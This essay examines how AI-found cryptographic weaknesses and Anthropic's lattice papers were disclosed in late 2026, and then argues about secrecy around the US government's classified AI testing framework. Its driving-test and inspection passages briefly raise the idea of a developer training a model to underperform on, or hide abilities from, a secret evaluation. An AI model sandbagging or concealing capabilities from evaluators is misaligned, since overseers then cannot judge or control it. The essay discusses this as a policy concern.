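On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In theory the algorithm is faster than earlier methods for keys far larger than anyone uses, but it is much slower for real keys. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky said the attack would need well over 2^1000 quantum operations (the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms) against even the weakest versions of the standards.

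Anthropic said the papers still lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys short. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

The second set is secret. OpenAI and Anthropic said in their joint statement of 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. These weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

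| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind the new standards | Some older encryption still in use |
| Practical danger | None with any realistic computer | "Significant" but not "immediate and widespread", according to US agencies |
| Who can check them | Anyone with the training | Only people whom the companies or governments have told |

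The undisclosed discoveries give organisations a strong reason to switch to post-quantum encryption quickly, while the lattice papers are at most a weak reason to hesitate. An organisation that confused the two might have stayed with the weaker encryption. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, warned against staying even when considering only the lattice papers, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA. His comment appears in Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

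### Private talks and public rumours

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Laboratories and the government begin private talks about AI and encryption, according to VandeHei |
| 15 November | An Anthropic employee shares a lattice paper with a workshop at MIT |
| 25 to 29 November | Rumours spread that a laboratory has broken RSA |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers |
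| 2 December | The NSA warns of a "significant threat", three agencies issue a calmer joint statement, and eight companies support the warning that night |
| 3 December | A British official confirms that the NSA's warning concerns a separate discovery |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic say that the undisclosed discoveries are theirs |

VandeHei reports, without naming sources, that in the summer talks Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, he writes, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. In their own statement, the companies say only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months".

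The general danger was publicly known. On 9 September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that AI might break public-key encryption. The government was also urging people to switch to post-quantum encryption, but its stated reason was quantum computers. On 1 October the NSA (2026) announced new post-quantum measures to protect national security systems against them. If the private talks had already begun to worry the agency, it was giving the right advice but only part of the reason.

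The missing part might have changed some minds. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, later said the new discovery ended the excuse that powerful quantum computers "may never turn up". Organisations that had used that excuse since the summer had not heard about the discovery.

The lattice work became known in a much less orderly way. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, an Anthropic employee had declined an invitation to a workshop of about 20 leading cryptographers at MIT. The night before it began, the employee posted a 283-page paper in the group's chat and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. The cryptographers read it overnight, and it dominated the workshop. The blog post *So Much for the Special Character*, by therandomarchivist, says that a session called "Understanding the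 Anthropic results" was later renamed "Discussion".

According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain the laboratories were withholding cryptographic discoveries. *Nature* reported the rumours the next day. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't directly reveal the text but lets anyone test guesses against it. Somebody had recovered the title by the next morning.

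By then the rumour had become a claim that a laboratory had "cracked" RSA-2048, the version of RSA that many websites and banks use. Elon Musk told his nearly 240 million followers, "I've heard this from a few people." The lattice paper had nothing to do with RSA. The workshop's cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess the paper, and promised a "forthcoming statement" on the group's website. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the site with almost no explanation, which made the rumours worse.

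Anthropic published no formal correction until it released the papers on the evening of 30 November. It could probably have said truthfully that it had not broken RSA. But it was also keeping a weakness in other encryption secret, with good reason, unless it found that weakness only in the last few days of November. Denying only the RSA claim would have invited questions about other encryption. This may be why Anthropic waited, but it has not explained its silence. When a false claim about another mathematical breakthrough spread on 4 December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, simply denied it.

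### The statements of 2 to 5 December

In its warning of 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In the main passage, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". It named no company or weakness.

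The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thought the agencies meant the joint statement for the general public and the warning for specialists (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). He also pointed out that the two are compatible, because an attack might already be possible for the few organisations that can afford the computing power, and become widespread only after someone improves it.

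That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting the NSA's advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that officials had briefed his company. "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote.

The NSA did not say whether its warning concerned the lattice papers, published two days earlier, but many readers assumed that it did. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treated the warning as a response to the papers. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported that the investor Nic Carter could not decide whether the papers or an undisclosed attack on older encryption had prompted it. But an unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was about a different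 discovery, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

Whitehouse, of the United Kingdom, was the first named official to say so. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

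This part of the secrecy is hard to defend. The NSA had already admitted that the discoveries affected encryption in use, so adding "this is not about the lattice papers" would have told an attacker almost nothing useful. The statement would have reassured organisations that the encryption the NSA was telling them to adopt was still sound. NIST's standards staff gave that reassurance a day later, saying that NIST had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards (NIST 2026).

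### The reported request to pause research

The NSA reportedly tried to restrict the research as well as news of it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times article based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. The request came before the rumours about RSA.

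The Financial Times gave a similar account. According to HeadTopics' summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the newspaper described a request to confine the work to tightly defined teams, which sounds more like a restriction than a halt. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. These reports support one another, but they may come from the same few people. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

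In mid-November, according to Faisal's summary of an article in The Information, Chen told OpenAI researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It is not clear whether he was responding to the NSA.

The companies' statement of 5 December does not mention a pause, but part of it reads like a reply. OpenAI and Anthropic defended testing their models' codebreaking abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They evidently want to limit who does this research while continuing to do it themselves.

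For support they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at MIT who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser distinguishes between being cautious about publishing discoveries and slowing the research that produces them. She welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers responsible disclosure essential when deployed systems are at risk. But she argues that modern cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also thinks nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a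 commercial interest in the subject.

Her argument is strong against a long pause. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third may well find one too. Some of the laboratories that could do so are in countries where the NSA cannot make requests. If American laboratories stopped looking, defenders might not learn of the next weakness until an attacker used it.

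Goldwasser's point about independent discovery does not address theft. VandeHei says intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the laboratories' work. A rival that cannot yet make a discovery might copy it, and every additional researcher and file makes that easier. This is a good reason to keep the research in a small, well-guarded team for a while, but a much weaker reason to stop it. If the Financial Times' version is right, the NSA and Goldwasser may disagree less than the headlines suggested, although a closed team would lose the independent review she values.

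The NSA's role is awkward in another way, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A team that reports weaknesses to the agency first gives it a chance to use them. In this case the NSA told everyone to replace the affected systems, which an agency that mainly wanted to keep reading other people's messages would not do. But it might behave differently with a weakness that only it and the team knew about.

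### What was told, what was withheld and from whom

| Information | What the public had learned by 6 December | What remained secret | Who knew more |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the risk exists | AI has found real weaknesses in some encryption now in use | Whether there are further findings | The two companies and the US government |
| How large and near it is | "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread" | How much time or computing power an attack would need | The same, and to an unknown extent Britain |
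| The evidence | A British official's word that the discovery is "valid" | The mathematics and any test results | The same, with technology companies receiving briefings |
| The method | Nothing | All of it | The fewest people |
| The rules and people that decide | The companies and the government consulted on what to disclose and when | Who had the final say, and whether the NSA asked for a pause | The companies and the agencies |

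The argument for withholding applies well to the method. Publishing the method would help attackers, and defenders hardly need it, because they can replace the weak encryption without knowing what is wrong with it. Programmers usually have to understand a software flaw before they can write a repair, but here the replacement already existed.

For the reason Goldwasser gives, the least certain premise is that attackers will not soon find the weakness themselves. Rediscovery is more dangerous here than with most software flaws because a spy who finds the weakness next year could also read messages recorded this year.

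Defenders need to know which systems to replace first, but telling them revealed part of the secret. On the day the warning came out, Valsorda compared the systems the NSA told operators to look for with those it still accepted as a stopgap. He inferred that the problem was probably with 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very common, and that RSA might be adequate for now. He also noticed that the agency had dropped an old objection to combining new and old methods, which he took as a sign of haste. By the next morning, Constantin (2026) had reported Valsorda's reading in *Prince*. No official has confirmed it, but two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which is consistent with it.

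An attacker can read the same lists. The NSA presumably accepted this risk because vaguer advice would have been useless to a bank that has thousands of systems and cannot replace them all in a week.

Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), a Turkish summary of press reports, says that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle had received briefings but were asking the government for more details. Two members of Congress also had to ask for a briefing.

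The missing details would have changed little for most people. Whitehouse said people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* reported that a spokesperson for the prime minister told people to keep their devices up to date and said banks, phone makers and browser companies would do the rest. But a journalist protecting a source, or a company with valuable designs, may need messages to stay secret for decades, and would have had good reason to want the warning earlier.

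Outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was too long, because OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as the methods. A warning on 2 December was quick if they found the weaknesses in November, but if they found them in July, spies had five more months to collect messages from organisations that might have switched sooner. A rival might learn something from exact dates about how fast the models are improving. But disclosing the month in which the companies told the government would reveal little about the mathematics, and it would let outsiders judge whether everyone involved had acted promptly.

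### Migration dates and markets

Several companies brought forward their plans. Cloudflare said it would move all its products and internal systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and planned to finish the most important systems earlier. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced they were moving away from P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve.

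The warning did not cause all of this by itself. Google had already set a target of 2029, and the US government had already brought its main deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Existing NSA rules required new national security purchases to support post-quantum encryption from 1 January 2027, 30 days after the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own findings to act on and might have moved just as fast without the NSA's warning. The British government saw no need for new dates. The NCSC still advised completing the highest-priority work by the start of 2031, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional.

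The financial reaction was sharpest in cryptocurrency. Bitcoin fell below $52,000 that week, and Constantin reports that it reached a two-year low. Bitcoin is especially sensitive to warnings about encryption because its owners use elliptic-curve signatures to prove that their coins are theirs. Cybersecurity shares rose, according to Sabah, which gives no figure.

Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the NSA's warning. Bitcoin had already slid on the rumours before Anthropic released its papers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026), an article on a site that mostly reposts others' work. The false claim about RSA, the lattice papers, the NSA's warning and Prince's remarks all came within five days, and other news also moves the price. Separating their effects would require hourly prices. Even then, the effects of the rumours and the warning would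 be hard to tell apart, because people who had believed the rumours may have taken the warning as proof.

Frightening news about encryption can evidently make people sell bitcoin, but this is limited evidence that it would cause a wider financial panic. Bitcoin is a poor model for an ordinary bank account because it has no deposit insurance, no central bank behind it and no single company that can upgrade everyone's software. CNN describes exhausted security teams and worried company boards but does not mention customers rushing to withdraw money from banks. Official silence did not prevent the alarm, since much of it came before any official had spoken.

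### Disagreement over the messaging

Most critics were angrier about the two weeks before 30 November than about the NSA's warning. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained that people had lost two nights' sleep and wasted money on consultants while nobody corrected the rumours. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a Cornell cryptographer and member of CIRG, told CNN that Anthropic had been "kind of lackadaisical" about its release date, which kept shifting. But he also said it was not CIRG's place to share the news, and another member admitted it had been "kind of dumb" to put up the website so early.

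Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, thought the lattice results had never needed secrecy and that everyone who kept them quiet had caused unnecessary panic. He is right that the results were harmless, but the people who first read them did not know that. The workshop's cryptographers took some time to work out whether there was an emergency, and Anthropic says it tested whether anyone could extend the attack to real systems. A short delay for those checks was reasonable. Once it was clear that there was no emergency, the risk of helping attackers no longer justified waiting, and a two-sentence summary would have done no harm even if the full papers were not ready.

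Mallory Knodel (2026) put more of the blame on the people who speculated. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, she wished that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure, and considered CIRG's assessment the most important part of the story. Her advice would be easier to follow if people knew that a disclosure was coming and when. Google's Project Zero gives people this information about software flaws, whereas those waiting for Anthropic's paper had a mysterious website and a changing date.

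Opinions of the government's warning were better but still mixed. James Lyne, head of the security training company SANS Institute, wished the laboratories had been quicker to deny the "death of encryption", but he praised the NSA and the NCSC for choosing their words carefully. "Only really now do we have the grown-ups in the room," he told CNN. He thought the process should work through private disclosure to governments. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson welcomed the attention the NSA had brought to preparations he had been urging for months. VandeHei called the cooperation between the companies and the government "smart, proactive thinking", and reported that the NSA had gone public sooner than even the companies expected.

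On the evening of 2 December, hours after the warning, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised how it had been communicated. Valsorda supported its substance but found it frustratingly hard to interpret, and he had to write a hurried guide so that other engineers could act on it. Large companies can employ people like him or ask the government for a briefing, but a small hospital or a town's water company probably can't. A plain list of what to replace first would have helped them more than another assurance that the threat was not immediate.

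## The argument that the public has a right to know

The companies and agencies that knew about the encryption discoveries decided among themselves what to tell everyone else. Critics of this kind of secrecy often say that the public has a right to know. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) defines this, in its core meaning, as a right that any individual holds against a government to know about its workings and dealings. The idea grew out of debates about press freedom after the Second World War and helped bring about the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

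Some early supporters of a right to know wanted it to cover everything a government knew. FOIA covers much less, and Mokrosinska defends this narrower scope. People need information to run their lives and make political choices, but they disagree about which information. Some would include facts about electronic surveillance, and a few might include a minister's medical records. In a democracy, legislators settle such disagreements by passing a law that defines both what the government must release and what it may withhold.

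A government could abuse exemptions to the right to know by applying them to whatever embarrasses it. The European Court of Human Rights provided a partial safeguard in 2013. Serbia's intelligence agency had refused to give information to a Belgrade organisation even after the country's information commissioner ordered it to, and the court ruled that this violated a human right. On this view, a country can limit the right to know, but an agency can't ignore the limits its country has set.

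The right to know is therefore too general to settle whether the White House should publish its framework for testing AI models. Four more specific arguments help more, though they don't all support publishing the same things.

### A say for the people at risk

The moral argument has three premises:

1. AI-assisted attacks would harm people who had no part in building the AI.
2. People whom a decision may seriously harm should have some say in it.
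3. Nobody can have a real say without knowing what the choice is and roughly how much is at stake.

If these premises are true, the public should know that a danger exists, how large it is and who decides what to do about it. The argument does not cover methods of attack, because a voter can judge a policy on biological weapons without knowing how to make them.

One could object that people already have a say through their elected politicians, who can hear secrets on their behalf. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) considers Congress well suited to this role because its members answer to voters and its rival parties have an incentive to expose each other's misconduct. A US president who approves a covert operation and wants to tell as few people as possible must still, by law, notify eight congressional leaders.

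Elected overseers can protect the public only if they know what is going on. Executive Order 14409, which set up the government's tests, doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. It also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Even Senator Warner, who helps oversee the intelligence agencies, complained that the standards were opaque.

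Voters also have to judge the overseers. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, an article in political philosophy, argues that elections can't check officials unless citizens have a right to the information they need to judge those officials. Voters can leave the details of test results to their representatives, as the objection shows, but a voter who knows nothing about the rules can't tell whether a senator is overseeing them well.

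### Checking for error and favouritism

Officials make mistakes, and some of them favour their friends. Outsiders can often detect this by comparing a decision with the rule behind it, but not if the rule is secret.

Suppose officials review two similar models and let one company release its model after five days but make the other wait 30. The second model may have been more dangerous, or its maker's chief executive may have criticised the president. Protect Democracy, which is suing to obtain the framework, says the Trump administration has a history of using regulatory power to set companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted its use of their technology. Hickok quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's boast that his department "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". None of this shows that officials have used the testing framework to punish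 anyone, but while the rules are secret, honest officials can't easily prove that they haven't.

The choice of "trusted partners", the organisations that get new models early, raises the same problem. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put their number at roughly 100 in August and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a strong model is valuable, and a company left off the list has no way to find out how to qualify.

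However, some policies fail if officials announce them. A restaurant that knows when a health inspector is coming will clean its kitchen first. Pozen gives lotteries and interventions in financial markets as other examples of government work that depends on anonymity or timing. An AI developer that knew the details of the government's test could train its model to do badly on it.

Immanuel Kant, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that if people can't reveal a secret plan without provoking universal opposition, the opposition must come from the plan's injustice. It therefore helps to ask why publicity would defeat a policy. Surprise restaurant inspections fail if owners know the date, but customers would still approve of the inspections. A policy of inspecting only restaurants owned by the mayor's opponents would fail if made public because nearly everybody would object.

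A city can publish its hygiene rules and still keep the date of an inspection secret. In *The Transparency Tax*, Woods (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about law in general, that openness has drawbacks but a government can be fully open about what the law requires while avoiding most of them.

### Time to prepare

People prepare only for dangers they know about. A hospital that learns attackers are getting faster may install security updates the day they are released instead of the following month.

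Knowing the rules also helps people prepare. When the government made Anthropic switch off two models in June, the company's customers learned without warning that officials could cut off an important supplier. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on such models. If these institutions knew when the government is allowed to withdraw a model, they could decide whether to pay for a second supplier.

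Publishing testing frameworks and risk reports can do good even though most people will never read them. It may be enough for one engineer at each hospital to read them, and a journalist or an insurer can pass on the important parts to thousands of others. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* also separates the right to information from whether people use it. Most citizens never attend a trial, but they still benefit from open courts, since a judge can't be sure that nobody is watching.

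The argument that warnings help people prepare is weaker for dangers that ordinary people can do little about. After the encryption warnings, for example, most people could do little except keep their devices up to date, and officials could have warned banks and technology companies privately. In such cases, the best reason for also telling the public is that somebody has to notice if the companies do nothing.

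Hickok complains that many cybersecurity professionals at critical infrastructure companies will not know the threshold in the government's test. They probably don't need to know it, because a power company would gain much more from hearing that a new model had crossed the threshold, and roughly what such a model can do, than from learning the exact score.

### Mistakes that outsiders catch

People who didn't design a test are often better at seeing what is wrong with it. De Mooy, for example, criticizes an older kind of threshold, which identifies powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them. An earlier US rule set the line at 10^26, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. De Mooy explains that developers can keep their training just below the line, that better algorithms achieve more with fewer calculations, and that cheap additional training can give a model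 new abilities without crossing it. She could make these criticisms because the number was public. If the NSA's classified threshold has an equally serious weakness, only people with access to it can point it out.

She also worries that several AI agents working together, sharing tools and information, might do harm that none could do alone, and that testing one model at a time may miss this risk. Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework deals with it.

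*White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. Without that definition, an auditor who knows what a bank did still can't tell whether it broke the rules.

There are two good objections to this argument. Foreign spies and criminals also read what governments publish, and experts with security clearances could look for mistakes without revealing the information to them. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the mistakes. Anthropic reported thousands of flaws in open-source software, even though anyone can read its code.

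Review by experts with security clearances is probably the best available option for test results that would help an attacker if published. But far fewer experts have clearances than don't, and those who do can't freely discuss their findings with colleagues. When Anthropic published its lattice papers, cryptographers anywhere could check them for errors. If a small cleared team approves a faulty test, the fault may go unnoticed for much longer.

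### Thompson and Pozen on secrecy

In his 1999 essay "Democratic Secrecy", the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that democratic values can justify secrecy as well as openness. Mokrosinska explains that, for Thompson, the secrecy must be necessary and there must be what he called "second order publicity about first order secrecy", which means a government may keep particular facts secret if it has been open about its policy of doing so. Thompson thought citizens might well agree to some secret policies if they had the chance.

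For example, Americans can't read the name of an undercover agent in a secret file, but the president's order on classification is public, so they know such files exist and can argue about the rules for classifying them. By this standard, the classified test of AI models is partly acceptable, because a published order says the government will classify it.

Thompson's condition does not prevent every abuse. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government had military secrets, and most would have approved, but few could have guessed that it was carrying out radiation experiments on people. Pozen uses this case, which Thompson and Amy Gutmann had discussed, to show that public rules about secrecy protect people only if the rules give them some idea of what the government might be hiding.

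Pozen adapted his distinction between deep and shallow secrets from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. If your boss holds a meeting about your performance and you don't know what was said, the discussion is a shallow secret if you know the meeting happened and a deep one if you don't. For governments, Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree. A secret is deeper if fewer people know about it, if they are all the same kind of official, if they know less, and if they find out later.

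Pozen argues that deep secrets are much harder to justify, mainly because nobody can challenge them. FOIA is of little use because people have to describe the records they want, and they can't describe something they have never imagined. He also points out that a deep secret can become shallow. The encryption discoveries were a deep secret to almost everyone outside the companies and the government until late November. The NSA's warning made them a shallow one, and engineers immediately began working out which systems were at risk.

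The testing framework is a fairly shallow secret, since the public knows its title, date and length (seven pages). According to VandeHei, the administration had also rejected or pulled back "several models." Those decisions were a deeper secret if they involved models that nobody outside knew about. Pozen's theory suggests that they deserve more attention than the framework.

Condon, a law professor, warns that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct by the government. People who know a secret exists can ask for the contents, but they may not get them. In mid-September the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records with almost everything blacked out, as Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The most informative part seems to have been the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

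### Two driving tests

Keeping a test's questions secret is different from keeping its standards secret. A written driving test might have 50 questions that nobody sees in advance, while everyone knows that it covers road signs and safe distances and that the pass mark is 43. The secrecy is sensible, since learners who knew the questions could memorise the answers without learning the rules of the road. Because the pass mark is public, a learner who scores 41 still knows why they failed, and a newspaper can complain that 43 is too low.

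Suppose the pass mark is secret too, and the examiner only tells learners whether they passed. Someone who fails can't tell whether they missed the mark by one question or failed because the examiner dislikes their family. The examiner could require a score of 48 from some people and 35 from others. If the pass mark falls to 30, the public can't find out until there are more accidents, even if the examiner is fair.

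The US government's test of AI models is closer to the driving test with a secret pass mark.

| | Driving test with a public pass mark | Driving test with a secret pass mark | US test of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public | Public | Public: advanced cyber abilities |
| Questions | Secret | Secret | Classified |
| Standard | Public | Secret | Classified |
| Who decides | Public | Public | Public: the director of the NSA |
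| What happens next | Public | Public | Partly public: up to 30 days of government access, with the rest of the framework withheld |

The government has a better case for hiding the exact threshold than for hiding the pass mark of a driving test. A learner who aims for exactly 43 still has to learn to drive, but a developer that aims just below the threshold might train its model to hide what it can do. Enemies might also learn from the threshold which kinds of attack worry the NSA. But the government could still publish a description in words, such as "able to break into a well-defended network without expert help".

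Companies that take part are also in a better position than learners who take a test with a secret pass mark, because officials may tell the companies how their models did and have shown some of them the framework. The comparison fits small companies, researchers and the public best.

The US government has already used the better kind of test. De Mooy points out that its export rules for encryption and computer hardware have for decades set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. Companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

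### The dispute over publishing the framework

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticised the executive order in June, before officials had finished the framework. She accepted that adversaries could use a public test to work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. But she pointed out that when the government judges the safety of drugs, cars and industrial sites, it publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. She also predicted that few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. Axios reported in August that US allies outside the process would have to guess how the policy worked.

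In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, led 28 organisations in writing to President Trump about the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that there may be good reasons to withhold parts of it, but says the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It also argues that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could help them entrench their position, and that Congress needs the framework to write AI laws.

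The signatories came from both left and right. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, names Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute among the conservative-leaning groups and Public Citizen among the left-leaning ones. These groups disagree about how much the government should regulate business, so their agreement suggests that the demand for publication isn't just a way of asking for stricter rules. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, credits the administration with good intentions but makes the same complaint about favouring a few large companies.

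Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public had "a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". This is a narrow demand, since a legal opinion about what the government may do to a company contains nothing that would help a hacker unless it describes a particular test.

The White House has said less about its reasons. It did not comment when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private, or when CBS News asked about it in September. It has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret, and its lawyers gave more formal grounds when they refused to release the framework in October.

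Pozen lists four general arguments for government secrecy, and the October letter relies on versions of three. Secrecy can keep harmful information from enemies, which is the letter's national-security claim. It can also let officials discuss options frankly, and Bot Mutiny reports that the letter claims protection for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. Secrecy can also protect information about private parties, such as the companies' customer lists. Pozen's fourth argument is that secrecy saves officials the work of checking each document, but this is a weak reason to withhold seven pages, which would take little work to check.

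Another point in the White House's favour is that the tests are voluntary, so companies might show officials less if they expected everything to become public. That would justify keeping the companies' submissions private, but it would hardly justify withholding the instructions the government gives them.

A Semafor columnist took a position between the two sides. He agreed that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, and that there is a reason the government doesn't test medicines or cars in secret. But he thought people shouldn't conclude the government was hiding something important, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of experience and regulation to make safe. On this view, nobody can yet certify that a model is safe, and the tests are mainly meant to give the government a head start on new abilities, including offensive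 ones it would want to keep private anyway.

The columnist is probably right that the framework contains no reliable test of safety, and that some of what the government learns should stay secret. But if the framework contains little, publishing it would do little harm. Customers may also assume that a model is safe because the government has reviewed it, and publishing the framework would correct that dangerous misunderstanding.

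The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hickok, De Mooy and the coalition all accept some secrecy about the tests. The dispute is mainly over whether to publish the rules and the reasons for decisions, and the case for publishing those is much stronger.

### Intermediate forms of disclosure

The most useful compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing is probably for governments to publish the criteria and keep the test questions secret. De Mooy wants the government to state which kinds of ability lead to a review, what evidence officials need and how the NSA's director decides, so that a developer can predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the rules will apply. She also wants a fixed list of possible outcomes, written reasons, a right of appeal and automatic permission to release the model if the review runs out of time. *Secret Law* (2018),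 a law review article on rules that governments keep from the public, proposes similar principles, including that governments should fully disclose how far secret law extends.

Developers can design around published criteria, and officials have to revise them as models change. Automatic release would be risky if testers found something alarming on the 29th day, though De Mooy would let the government continue a restriction if it named its legal authority and gave its reasons.

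Unclassified summaries would tell people what the government has done, as well as what it says it will do. De Mooy suggests publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, and promptly telling the public whenever a review leads to a restriction. Such figures would have shown that the administration was rejecting models, but not how any of those models could attack a network. However, the agency that writes a summary can choose flattering figures or be so vague that readers learn nothing. Because there are so few frontier models each year, even a total might let investors guess which company had a model rejected.

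With delayed release, the public eventually gets the full information, and officials know that someone will check their work. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws already works this way. Delay works less well for rules because, as Pozen notes, people who learn about a policy after officials have settled it have lost their chance to influence it. AI also changes so quickly that a report on a model may be mostly of historical interest after two years.

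Independent reviewers with security clearances could examine the most sensitive evidence immediately. The United States already does this for some electronic surveillance, and also publishes summaries. A special court reviews the government's requests in secret, four congressional committees receive its important rulings under a 2008 law, and the public gets yearly totals. But the court has approved nearly all the requests, and critics call it a rubber stamp. It may be too lenient, or the government may bring only strong cases. People who can't read the requests can't tell which, so they have to trust the reviewers instead of the agency.

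The companies have promised some independent review. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page agreement with the White House that includes third-party audits and evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could catch some mistakes that a company's own staff overlook. But each company will hire its own auditor, and the auditors' job is to monitor the models, so someone else would have to check how the government decides which models to hold back.

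## Public engagement: what it is and what has been tried

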